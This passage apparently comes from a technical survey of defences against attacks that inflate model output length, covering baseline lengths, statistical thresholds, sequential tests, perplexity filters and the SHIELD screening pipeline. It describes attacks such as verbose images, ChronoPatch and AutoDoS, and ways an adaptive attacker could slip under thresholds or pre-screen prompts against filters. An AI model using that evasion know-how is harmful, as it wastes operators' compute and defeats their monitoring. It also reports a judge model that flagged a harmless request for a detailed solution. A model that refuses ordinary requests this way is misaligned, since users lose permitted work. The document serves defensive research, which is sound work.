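| Prompt | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| "What is the planet closest to the Sun?" | 10 |
| "Which is the largest ocean on Earth?" | 18 |
| "What is shown in this image?" | 68 |
| "What is the content of this image?" | 71 |
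| "Please provide a description for this image." | 96 |
| "Describe the content of this image." | 107 |
| "Describe this image." | 129 |

The last five prompts ask for much the same thing, but the longest average output is 1.9 times the shortest. The language of the prompt also affected length. Responses to requests for a description averaged 107 tokens in French, 118 in Chinese and 133 in Japanese, compared with 96 for the similar English request. Some of that difference may come from how the model splits each language into tokens rather than from fuller descriptions.

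The content of the image also affects output length. Zhan and colleagues sorted 40 MS-COCO images into six groups by the number of objects they contained, from one object to between 12 and 16. All the images had the same resolution, yet average output lengths ranged from 95 to 482 tokens. In broad collections of photographs, these differences mostly average out. Replacing MS-COCO with ImageNet, where pictures often center on one object, shortened average outputs by 3 to 16% in the three studies, except with the original BLIP, where it made almost no difference. A service that receives mostly street scenes or scanned documents could still have a very different baseline from one that receives product photographs.

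### Decoding settings

The decoding method has little effect on short captions such as BLIP-2's, but it matters more for models that write longer answers. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 64 tokens for InstructBLIP with nucleus sampling. Fu and colleagues used the same question and language model with greedy decoding and measured 86. Random differences between the photographs selected are unlikely to explain the gap, because with a standard deviation of about 20 tokens, an average over 200 images has a standard error of only 1.4. The decoding method is the most obvious remaining difference, although software versions or other default settings may have contributed.

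In one experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, greedy decoding produced 68 tokens. Sampling produced 63 at a temperature of 0.7 and 81 at 1.0, where the model chooses less probable tokens more often. Changing how many candidate tokens nucleus sampling could draw from made almost no difference to output length.

The largest change came from a setting meant to prevent repetition. When Fu and colleagues forbade any pair of consecutive tokens from occurring twice, the average output on ordinary images tripled, from 68 to 207 tokens. They suggest that the ban forced the model into alternative phrasings. It may also have blocked the usual way of ending an answer. Common implementations count the prompt as well as the answer, and this model's prompt template contains a full stop followed by the end-of-turn token. The ban would then prevent the model from ending its turn right after a full stop, where answers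 normally end.

Milder controls change average length less. *ChronoPatch* tested a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty shortened Qwen3-VL-8B's ordinary answers by 4% and lengthened InternVL3-8B's by 7%.

### One model with two baselines

Ordinary output length can vary widely even for the same model. InternVL3-8B's ordinary answers on MS-COCO were 244 tokens long in *ChronoPatch* but 76 in the study by Fu and colleagues, although both used the same decoding method and cap.

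The choice of photographs cannot explain much of this difference, because the model's average in *ChronoPatch* stayed between 236 and 244 tokens across three image collections. The most likely cause is the prompt. Fu and colleagues asked what the image showed, while *ChronoPatch* describes its instructions only as semantically equivalent across models. If those instructions asked for a description, the results on Qwen2.5-VL-3B suggest the answers would be longer, but no rewording tested there increased length by as much as a factor of 3.2.

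Repetition may explain some of the remaining difference. The *ChronoPatch* experiments used no repetition controls, and about 8% of the four-token sequences in InternVL3's ordinary answers repeated earlier ones, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3-VL, even though Qwen3-VL's answers were longer. A few of InternVL3's ordinary answers may therefore have looped until they reached the length cap. If roughly 9% did, and nearly all their text was repeated, the others would have averaged about 167 tokens. That is still more than twice the 76 tokens in the other study, so loops alone would not explain the whole difference.

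### Estimating a baseline in practice

An operator therefore has to estimate the baseline from ordinary requests to the deployed model version, with its actual system prompt and decoding settings, rather than take it from a published table, even one for the same model. Each type of request needs a separate estimate. If half of a service's users ask InternVL3-1B for descriptions averaging 398 tokens and half ask for one-word answers averaging 3, the overall average is about 200 tokens, which is typical of neither group. If the share of descriptions then rises to 60%, the average rises to 240 without any change in the model or any attack.

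The number of images needed to estimate a model's average output length depends on how much the lengths vary. MiniGPT-4's output lengths have a standard deviation of 48 tokens, so an average over 100 images has a 95% margin of error of about 9 tokens, or a fifth of the average. With 1,000 images, the margin falls to about 3 tokens. Estimating how often ordinary answers are extremely long takes even more data.

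*ChronoPatch* calibrates its attack similarly. While making the altered patches less visible, it requires the answer to stay above a minimum length, which is the length of the image's ordinary answer multiplied by 1.3 for BLIP-Large and LLaVA-1.5 and by 2 for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. According to the paper, ordinary lengths differ too much between models to use a single value.

An operator should also measure the baseline again after replacing the model with a larger or newly tuned version, rewriting the system prompt, turning on reasoning or changing a repetition setting. The ban on repeated token pairs tripled ordinary output length without changing the model's weights, and a monitor still using the old baseline could flag the longer answers as an attack.

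## How well a length threshold can separate the two

An operator who knows a model's baseline output length can flag every request whose output exceeds a chosen number of tokens. This will also flag some ordinary requests, and how many depends on how generation ends.

### The chance of stopping at each token

At step t, a model that is still generating selects the EOS token with some probability p_t. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls this probability the *hazard*, a term from survival analysis, the statistics of times to failure or death. An output lasts longer than n tokens only if the model selects something other than EOS n times in a row. The stopping probabilities depend on the text so far, and sampling makes that text vary, so *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) averages over all the texts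 the model might generate:

P(L > n) = E[(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)]

where L is the output length, counting EOS.

In the simplest case, the probability that the output ends is p at every step. The chance of exceeding n tokens is then (1 − p)^n, the average length is 1/p, and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p. When p is small, the standard deviation is almost equal to the average.

MiniGPT-4 averaged 45.3 tokens on ordinary MS-COCO photographs. If its probability p of stopping were the same at every token, p would be 2.2%, 1% of its outputs would exceed 206 tokens, and about one in 92,000 would exceed 512.

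Most cost-inflating inputs work by lowering p_t. *PD³F* (2025), which proposes a defense for text models, tracked the model's raw score for EOS during three kinds of attack and found that it stayed low throughout generation. If the stopping probability were constant, it would have to fall to about one in 4,900, roughly a hundredth of its ordinary value, for 90% of MiniGPT-4's outputs to reach a 512-token cap.

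### Comparison with measured spreads

The table compares the standard deviations that Gao and colleagues reported for ordinary MS-COCO images with those that a constant stopping probability would produce.

| Model | Average length | Reported SD | SD with constant p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 19.9 | 63.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 44.8 |

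The reported figures must describe the spread across individual outputs, because averages over 1,000 images would differ between runs by only a token or two. That spread includes both differences between photographs and the randomness of sampling.

Only MiniGPT-4's output lengths vary about as much as a constant stopping probability would predict. The other three models' output lengths vary much less, which is what happens when the stopping probability is near zero at first and rises once the caption is complete. Mixing outputs with different stopping probabilities pushes the standard deviation above the average length. Both effects could be present in MiniGPT-4 and roughly cancel out, so the close match doesn't prove that its stopping probability is constant.

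In text models, output lengths can have a standard deviation near the mean and still have a much heavier tail than in the constant case. The scheduling study generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The standard deviation averaged 1.09 times the mean, close to the constant case. But the 99th percentile averaged 10.8 times the median, compared with 6.6 for an exponential distribution, the continuous version of that case. The exponential distribution passed a test of fit for only 10.7% of prompts, while a log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t, passed for 93.1%.

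According to the paper, this happens because stopping rates differ between responses to the same prompt. For example, a model that has opened a bracket in a structured data file will hardly ever stop before closing it. If the density of stopping rates p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), then for large n the chance that a response exceeds n tokens is proportional to n^(−α).

The benefit of raising the threshold depends on how ordinary output lengths are distributed. If 1% of ordinary outputs exceed a threshold, doubling it reduces the false positive rate to 0.01% when the stopping probability is constant, but only to 0.25% when the lengths have a power-law tail with α = 2.

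### A threshold from the average and standard deviation

Cantelli's inequality gives a limit on false positives that holds for any distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ:

P(L ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For k = 10, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. The next table applies this to the same four models. Its last column uses the same inequality with the average and standard deviation of output length for verbose images, which gives an upper limit on the share of attacks the threshold could catch.

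| Model | Threshold, μ + 10σ | Average with verbose images | Verbose outputs above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 30 | 319 | at least 66% |
| BLIP-2 | 41 | 227 | at least 54% |
| InstructBLIP | 263 | 140 | at most 18% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 521 | 321 | none |

The threshold works reasonably well for the two captioning models. For InstructBLIP it is far above the average attacked length, and for MiniGPT-4 it is above the 512-token cap, so no output can reach it. The threshold misses even a sevenfold increase in MiniGPT-4's output length because the lengths of its ordinary outputs vary so much.

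The same problem arises with newer models that give long answers. In the *ChronoPatch* experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged about 403 tokens under a cap of 1,024. A threshold ten standard deviations above that average would fit under the cap only if the standard deviation were below 62 tokens, or 15% of the average. Even BLIP, whose captions were the most uniform in length of the four models, had a standard deviation of 20% of its average length.

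Cantelli's inequality is this cautious because it allows for the worst possible distribution. For MiniGPT-4, that would mean outputs of about 40 tokens in 100 cases out of 101 and 521 tokens in the remaining one. If the operator can assume that ordinary lengths have a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality applies, and the chance that a length is more than k standard deviations from the average is at most 4/(9k²). Keeping that chance to 1% requires a threshold 6.7 standard deviations above the average instead of ten. This lowers MiniGPT-4's threshold to 362 tokens and InstructBLIP's to 196, but InstructBLIP's is still above its average output length under attack.

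### What measured percentiles gain

An operator with a sample of ordinary outputs can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their lengths, which gives a false positive rate of about 1% without using either inequality. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) set its detector's threshold similarly, at the 90th percentile of scores on safe examples, separately for each of three models, which implies a false positive rate of about 10%.

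The 99th percentile can't be calculated from the average and standard deviation alone, so the table uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. This assumption gives a rough estimate of the gain.

| Model | Cantelli threshold | Log-normal 99th percentile | Percentile divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 41 | 19 | 2.2 |
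| InstructBLIP | 263 | 124 | 1.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 521 | 232 | 5.1 |

All four thresholds fall by about half or more, and all are now below the average attacked length. For MiniGPT-4, at least 32% of attacked outputs must exceed 232 tokens, because the average is 321 and outputs are capped at 512. If the true tail is heavier than log-normal, as in the chatbot data, the percentiles will be higher.

The last column also shows how long an adaptive attack could make outputs without being detected. An attacker who knows the threshold can aim for outputs just below it, which on MiniGPT-4 would still be five times the ordinary average length. Some existing attacks may already stay under such a threshold, even though they weren't designed to. LLaVA-1.5's answers in *ChronoPatch* averaged 185 tokens under attack, 1.45 times their ordinary length. If the relative spread of its ordinary answers is similar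 to InstructBLIP's, their 99th percentile would be around 247 tokens.

Sample size limits how precisely an operator can set a percentile. With 1,000 ordinary outputs and a threshold at the tenth longest, the actual false positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 outputs and a threshold at the longest, it can range from 0.03% to 3.6%. These ranges assume that future requests resemble the sample.

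### Outputs cut off at the cap

An output that reaches a 512-token cap shows only that the model would have written at least 512 tokens. Such an observation is called *right-censored*, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models the lengths of reasoning outputs this way. An unfinished output contributes only the probability of lasting until the cap, while a finished one also contributes the hazard at the length where it ended, meaning the rate of ending there among outputs that had lasted that long.

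With a constant stopping probability, this leads to a simple estimate:

p = finished outputs / total tokens generated

If MiniGPT-4 has the same probability p of stopping at each token, its average of 321 tokens under attack implies that p is about 1/503 and that 36% of outputs reach the cap. Estimating p as 1/321 would be wrong because it counts outputs cut off by the cap as if the model had ended them itself. With that value of p, the average output under the cap would be only about 256 tokens.

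A constant stopping probability does not fit the results for BLIP-2. Gao and colleagues measured average attacked lengths of 62, 109, 227 and 418 tokens with caps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. A stopping probability of 1/75 would explain the first average, but it would keep the average below 75 however high the cap. The measured averages rose with the cap, staying between 41% and 48% of it. Unless the attack was stronger at higher caps, some outputs must end early while others have almost no tendency to stop.

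Cutting outputs off at a cap also limits what a threshold can achieve. If about 9% of InternVL3-8B's ordinary answers loop until the cap, which is consistent with the repetition figures in *ChronoPatch*, any length threshold that flags attacks reaching the cap will also flag those answers, so its false positive rate will be at least about 9%. Raising the cap might separate the two groups, but only if the ordinary loops eventually end.

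Changing the cap also changes the baseline average an operator measures, because the log-t distribution has such a heavy tail that its average is infinite without a cap.

The length count must include every generated token, not just the visible text. Zhang and colleagues found that for ordinary images, the full output contained only one token beyond the visible text, the EOS token. For their attack, counting only the visible text would miss most of the output.

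### ROC curves

Each threshold gives one pair of true and false positive rates, and a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows the pairs for all thresholds. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary request, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

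If MiniGPT-4 had a constant probability of stopping at each token, 1/45.3 on ordinary images and 1/503 on verbose images, output length would separate the two with an AUROC of 0.92, though individual thresholds would perform less well than that figure suggests.

| False positive rate | Threshold in tokens | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103 | 81% |
| 1% | 206 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 309 | 54% |
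| 0.01% | 413 | 44% |

These illustrations come from a simple model, and real lengths are more spread out. They still show why AUROC alone is not enough for a service that can tolerate few false alarms, since most of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates too high for that service.

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The models it studied refine many positions of a text together instead of generating one token after another. As the generation length rose from 64 to 512 tokens, AUROC held steady but the true positive rate at a fixed threshold fell. One of the detector's scores was a sum over positions that grew with length. Dividing it by the number of positions kept a threshold set at one length valid at another. A monitor that adds up a score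 over all generated tokens needs a similar correction, or it will flag long answers just for being long.

### Separate thresholds for different requests

Much of the spread in ordinary lengths comes from differences between requests. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt to measure how much of this spread an operator could predict. For chat prompts on Qwen-2.5-7B, guessing the same length every time missed a prompt's median length by 265 tokens on average. A predictor that used the model's internal state after reading the prompt reduced the error to 114 tokens. For math problems, the error fell from 60 to 30 tokens.

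Output length varies even when the prompt is fixed. In six examples from Wang and colleagues, the longest answer to a prompt was two to four times as long as the median answer. A threshold for a single prompt must therefore be well above the expected length. If the threshold is based on a length predicted from the model's internal state, an altered image that makes the model likely to write a long answer might also raise the predicted length, and therefore the threshold.

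A simpler method is to sort requests into types and give each type its own threshold. Figures in *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) show both the benefit and the limits of this method. The attack adds a prefix to a text prompt to make a reasoning model output repeated doubts about its own reasoning. Without the attack, R1-7b averaged 424 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 1,271 on the harder MATH-500.

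The published margins are 95% confidence intervals for averages over 100 questions, so the spread across questions is about five times as wide: roughly 86 tokens for GSM8K and 970 for MATH-500. Cantelli's inequality then gives these thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 1%:

| Requests | Threshold in tokens | Average length under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 1,281 | 7,847 to 13,346 |
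| MATH-500 only | 10,970 | 6,661 to 9,578 |
| Both in equal numbers | 8,930 | |

The ranges cover two versions of the attack, with and without access to the model's parameters. With a common threshold, the weaker version's average attack on a GSM8K question would go undetected. A separate threshold for GSM8K would stop it after 1,281 tokens. On MATH-500, however, the separate threshold is higher than the common one. It is also above the average output length of both versions, so an attacker who can choose the question would choose a hard one.

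### Tests that compare two groups

Two-sample tests check whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of outputs in each set that are no longer than a given length, and uses the largest difference between the two shares across all lengths. With 1,000 outputs in each set, a difference of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The Mann–Whitney test pairs every output in the first set with every output in the second and counts the pairs in which the first set's output is longer, with ties counting as half. Dividing that count by the number of pairs gives the AUROC.

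A statistically significant difference in average length between two groups can be useless for judging a single request. In the verbose-image experiments, random noise raised MiniGPT-4's average output on ImageNet from 41 to 48 tokens, with standard deviations of about 53. Over 1,000 images, this difference is almost three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet if lengths follow the constant-probability model, a noisy image produces a longer output than a clean one in only about 54% of pairs, so the length of one output is little help in telling whether its image contained noise.

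If one of the sets contains a single request, the Mann–Whitney test depends only on how that request's length ranks among the ordinary lengths, so it amounts to the percentile threshold.

Group tests are also poor at finding rare attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the attacks can change the shares that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares by at most 0.01 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small would take several hundred million requests in each set. If attacks make up 1% of requests, about 37,000 requests in each set could be enough, provided nothing else about the traffic has changed.

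These tests are better suited to checking whether a baseline is still valid. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on features of generated text to detect whether a provider has modified a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends the same prompt repeatedly to two services and compares the average log-probabilities for the first response token. An operator could test output lengths in the same way after a software update, using a fixed set of ordinary images.

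### Tests that accumulate evidence

Sequential tests examine observations one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The *sequential probability ratio test (SPRT)* asks which of two known distributions is producing the observations. After each one, it adds the logarithm of

probability under attack / probability under ordinary use

to a running total. It decides for "attack" if the total reaches an upper limit A and for "ordinary" if it reaches a lower limit B. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which uses the test to calculate how many queries an attacker needs, sets A = log[(1 − ε)/ε] and B = −A to keep both error rates at or below ε.

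In the MiniGPT-4 example, every token other than EOS adds log[(1 − 1/503)/(1 − 1/45.3)], or about 0.0203, to the log-likelihood ratio. For ε = 1%, the decision threshold A is 4.6, which an output reaches after 226 tokens. All unfinished outputs of the same length have the same total, so the SPRT is equivalent to a length threshold. A sequential test improves on a length threshold only if it also uses other information from each token, such as the probability of EOS or the degree of repetition. The error limits also assume that observations are independent, but successive tokens in a text depend strongly on one another.

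The *cumulative sum (CUSUM)* test asks whether the observations have changed at some unknown point. It keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + Z_i)

and raises an alarm when S_i reaches a threshold h. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Z_i is the same log-likelihood ratio as in the SPRT, and the test finds the step at which a model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence. Because the total returns to zero during ordinary text, a long normal beginning does not count as evidence against a later change. This would suit an attack such as Hidden Tail, in which a normal answer comes before the run of control tokens.

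*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applied CUSUM to prompts with an adversarial ending meant to bypass safety training. The test tracked entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token, standardized against the fixed system prompt. On LLaMA-2-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82, and 79.6% of its alarms fell inside the adversarial ending. Half of the prompts were attacks and the threshold was chosen to maximize F1, so the alarms would be much less reliable in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer.

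CUSUM can also accumulate evidence over several requests from one user. *SafeDream* (2026) does this over the turns of a conversation, subtracting the average score of harmless conversations at each turn. Doing the same with output length would help with InstructBLIP, where the Cantelli threshold catches at most 18% of verbose images. The outputs for these images are on average 3.8 standard deviations longer than the ordinary mean. If the test subtracts 2 from each standardized length and raises an alarm at 5, an ordinary request lowers the total by 2 on average and an attack raises it by about 1.8. Three attacks in a row would therefore typically raise the alarm, but so would one ordinary answer of 204 tokens.

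### How often a flag is right

A per-request test has to cope with the rarity of attacks. If a share π of requests are attacks, and the test has true positive rate T and false positive rate F, its precision is

πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that the test flags 95% of attacks (T) and 1% of ordinary requests (F). Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary requests. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

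For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%, to about one in 10,500. An operator would need more than 10,000 ordinary outputs to set a threshold at so extreme a percentile. Under Cantelli's inequality, the threshold would have to be 103 standard deviations above the average, which is 342 tokens for BLIP-2 and about 4,900 for MiniGPT-4. In the illustrative ROC table, a false positive rate of 0.01% comes with a true positive rate of 44%, and about 31% of flags would be correct.

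A second test on the flagged requests can improve precision. If it had the same two rates as the first and made its errors independently, about 90 attacks and 100 ordinary requests would remain, for a precision of 47%. The errors are unlikely to be independent when both tests respond to length, because an ordinary request for a long description could trigger both.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried a two-stage system on mostly harmless traffic, using their CUSUM test to decide which prompts to send to a larger safety model. The system preserved detection quality but saved only 17 to 22% of the calls to the larger model, because the first test had to send it about four out of five prompts to avoid missing attacks.

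Rare attacks also do little damage. If one request in 10,000 contained a verbose image that made MiniGPT-4's output seven times as long, the total number of generated tokens would rise by about 0.06%. If one in 100 did, the total would rise by about 6%, and 49% of the requests flagged by a test with the same rates as before would be attacks.

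## Tests of detectors that examine the input

An input detector can prevent nearly all the extra computation from any attack it catches, while a length threshold can trigger only after the model has generated the extra tokens. The most thoroughly tested input detectors work on text prompts.

### Perplexity filters

Many attacks on text models use prompts that no person would write, such as strings of rare characters or unrelated word fragments. A perplexity filter looks for them by measuring how predictable a prompt is to a language model. The model computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is p(x), the probability of the whole prompt x. The filter adjusts for the prompt's length and compares the result with a threshold based on ordinary prompts.

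Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, used a version that averages over characters:

PPL(x) = exp[−log p(x) / N]

where N is the number of characters. A value of 3 means that each character was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely ones. Averaging over tokens can make gibberish look more normal, because a tokenizer may split a rare character into several tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict from the first.

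They set the threshold using 735 real user prompts from OASST1, a public collection of conversations with assistants. Each attack prompt in the test had made a model generate at least 20,000 tokens. One search method, which turns random numbers into tokens without regard to grammar, produced 805 of these prompts. Another, which uses a diffusion language model to turn the numbers into English, produced 293. The table also includes two existing guard models, Llama Guard 3 and a detector from ProtectAI.

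| Prompts | Perplexity per character | Flagged at 1% threshold | Flagged at 5% threshold | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user prompts | 1.9 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Attacks, gibberish | 38,000 | 100% | 100% | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Attacks, English | 3.6 | 67.9% | 94.2% | 16.4% | 9.6% |

The filter caught all the gibberish, but about a third of the English prompts passed the stricter threshold. Even those English prompts contained invented product names and sentences that broke off midway, so better-written attacks would probably be harder to catch. An attacker who knows the filter could also run it on a batch of prompts and send only the ones that pass.

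If one prompt in 100 were an English attack of this kind, 38% of the alarms would be correct at the stricter threshold and 16% at the looser one. These figures depend on the false positive rate, which was measured on the same 735 prompts used to set the threshold. Only eight of those prompts were flagged at the stricter threshold, so the rate on new traffic could be quite different.

The guard models missed most attacks of both kinds. Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect harmful content, and the ProtectAI model is designed to detect text meant to override a system's instructions. A prompt that leads to a very long answer may contain neither.

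A filter that scores the whole prompt can also miss a short piece of gibberish inside a long ordinary text. Suppose a 2,000-character prompt has a perplexity of 1.9 except for a 40-character fragment with a perplexity of 1,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then only 2.15. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes a version of the filter that scores consecutive windows of the prompt separately. A window that covered just the fragment would have a perplexity of 1,000, but testing many windows per prompt also makes ordinary prompts more likely to exceed the threshold in at least one window.

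### Fluent prompts and model judges

Perplexity is little help in detecting attacks written in normal language. *Crabs* (2024) introduced AutoDoS, which asks for a large task divided into many detailed subtasks. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) trains a reasoning model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. The training penalizes the model for drifting from its original way of writing, which keeps the puzzles fluent.

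*ReasoningBomb* also analyzes what any detector could achieve. Let P be the distribution of ordinary prompts X and responses Y, and Q the distribution for attacks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P) measures how far apart the two are. It is the average, over attacks, of the logarithm of how many times more probable a case is under Q than under P. It splits into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + E[D(Q_Y|X‖P_Y|X)]

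The first term concerns the prompts and the second the responses to them. An input detector has only the first term to work with, and that limits its accuracy. For a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, a standard result requires

T log(T/F) + (1 − T) log[(1 − T)/(1 − F)] ≤ D(Q_X‖P_X)

To catch 90% of attacks with 1% false positives, a detector needs a divergence of at least 3.8 between attack prompts and ordinary prompts. This means that an attack prompt must be, by geometric mean, about 46 times as common among attacks as among ordinary requests. If an attacker sends requests that ordinary users also send, no input detector can reach this accuracy, however well it analyzes the text.

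Most fluent attacks still make somewhat unusual requests, so a detector that considers meaning can help. An operator can ask a second language model whether the prompt is likely to cause excessive output. This model can detect an unreasonable number of subtasks even when every sentence reads normally.

Its main weakness is that ordinary users also ask for long or detailed answers. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that flagged a harmless combinatorics problem because the user had asked for a "detailed solution". The judge had been instructed to treat requests for detailed explanations as a sign of attack.

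The judge is also a language model, so an attacker could try to slow it down too. Sivaroopan and colleagues propose a tight limit on its output, which is practical because it only has to return one of two labels. If it reaches the limit, the operator can treat the prompt as suspicious.

### SHIELD

SHIELD combines a judge with two faster tests. A prompt that fails any of the three stages goes no further.

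1. An embedding model converts the prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, and the system compares this vector with those of known attack prompts. It rejects the prompt if the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.6.
2. A string search checks whether the prompt contains a fragment of one of the most similar known attacks. This can catch a short harmful fragment in a long harmless text, which the similarity search tends to miss because the harmless text dominates the vector.
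3. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, judges the remaining prompts. It receives the most similar known attacks as examples to compare against.

When an attack passes all three stages and causes excessive output, the system tries parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the target model until it finds the shortest part that still causes excessive output. It adds that part to the database. For a new type of attack, it also rewrites the judge's instructions and keeps the versions that work best on labeled examples. This raised F1 by about 30 percentage points on EOGen, an attack that mixes meaningful text with meaningless fragments.

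The main test compared SHIELD with a perplexity filter and an existing model judge, called the harm filter, on attacks against LLaMA2. The GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL attacks use meaningless text. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Attack | Type of prompt | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | fluent | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| GCG-DoS | meaningless | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
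| EOGen | mixed | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |
| RL-GOAL | meaningless | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |

The perplexity filter did badly only on AutoDoS, where its F1 was 36.5. If nearly all its alarms there were correct, it caught about 22% of the attack prompts. On the other three attacks, it scored within four points of SHIELD, and it did slightly better than SHIELD on EOGen, although the paper states that SHIELD consistently achieved the highest scores. The computationally heavy judge is therefore useful mainly against fluent prompts.

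SHIELD would probably perform worse in service than it did in this test, for two reasons. Its database started with 15 prompts from each of the four attack types, so SHIELD had examples of every type before the test began. The ordinary prompts came from collections of school math problems, multiple-choice questions, sentence completions and short programming tasks. None of these collections consists of requests for long reports or lists, the ordinary requests most likely to resemble AutoDoS, so the false positive rate could be much higher among users who want long documents.

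The similarity threshold of 0.6 was also a cautious choice based on limited data. Sivaroopan and colleagues chose it because it produced no false positives on 100 validation prompts. Even if all 100 had been ordinary, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### What screening costs

SHIELD's similarity search took 97 milliseconds per prompt, the string search 63, and the judge 1,600. Catching an attack in the first two stages takes about a tenth as long as running all three. But an ordinary prompt has to pass every stage, which takes 1.76 seconds, and in most services nearly all prompts are ordinary.

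Whether screening saves computing time depends on how common attacks are. In the LingoLoop experiments on images, an attack added about 31 seconds to the response time of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Assuming that SHIELD caught every attack of that size and that a second of screening used as much computation as a second of generation, it would save computing time only if more than roughly one request in 17 were an attack. A perplexity filter needs just one parallel pass over the prompt, so it can save computing time at a much lower attack rate.

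An operator could run the judge while the target model is generating, and stop generation if the judge flags the input. Users would not have to wait for the judge, but the operator would still pay for its computation on every request.

### Images

All three stages of SHIELD examine text, but most image attacks leave the text prompt unchanged. An altered photograph can come with the question "What is shown in this image?", which any sensible text filter will pass. The joint attack by Ni and colleagues also alters the prompt, which a text filter could examine.

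The nearest equivalent to SHIELD's first stage would be a similarity search over image embeddings. Gao and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how much their attack changes such an embedding. On a scale where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, the average cosine similarity between original images and their verbose versions ranged from 0.965 to 0.971 across four target models and two image collections.

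The similarity is only weakly related to the attack's strength. On BLIP-2 with MS-COCO photographs, verbose images had a similarity of 0.970 and produced 227 tokens on average, while images made with the older sponge method had a similarity of 0.977 and produced 23. The comparison did not include random noise, so it does not show whether 0.97 is unusual for a harmlessly edited picture.

The test also requires the original image, which an operator normally doesn't have. A database of known attack images would not solve this, because an embedding search that matches an altered photograph would usually match the original too.

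A checksum can recognize exact copies of a known attack image without matching the ordinary image it was made from. Attackers have a reason to send such copies, because computing one verbose image for BLIP-2 took about 67,000 joules, while the service used only about 306 joules more to process it than to process an ordinary image. An attacker would have to submit it about 220 times to waste as much of the service's energy as it took to make. But changing a single pixel changes the checksum, so this method catches only attackers who resend an image unaltered.

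### Transforming the image

An operator can also alter every incoming image slightly to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern. *ChronoPatch* tested four such transformations on Qwen3-VL-8B. JPEG compression discards fine detail, Gaussian blur averages neighboring pixels, random resizing and padding shifts the picture's position and scale, and quantization reduces the number of possible color values. The first two numerical columns give the increase over ordinary images. The last column, calculated from the first, is the attack's output length without the transformation divided by its length with it.

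| Transformation | Increase in length | Increase in response time | Length without / with transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.7% | 142.4% | 1.00 |
| JPEG compression | 59.2% | 67.1% | 1.32 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.0% | 61.1% | 1.35 |
| Random resizing and padding | 67.9% | 74.6% | 1.25 |
| Quantization | 45.5% | 49.7% | 1.45 |

The transformations removed between 39% and 59% of the extra length. The exact benefit is uncertain because the paper reports two different length increases for the untransformed attack. The increase was 110.7% in this test and 132.5% in the main experiment, although response time rose by 142.4% in both.

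Patches that replace part of the picture may survive compression better than the faint patterns used in verbose images, so the results may not apply to other attacks. An attacker who searches for patches by querying a service, with only response length as feedback, will also adapt to the transformations the service applies. If the service compresses every image, the search will favor patches that work after compression.

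### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

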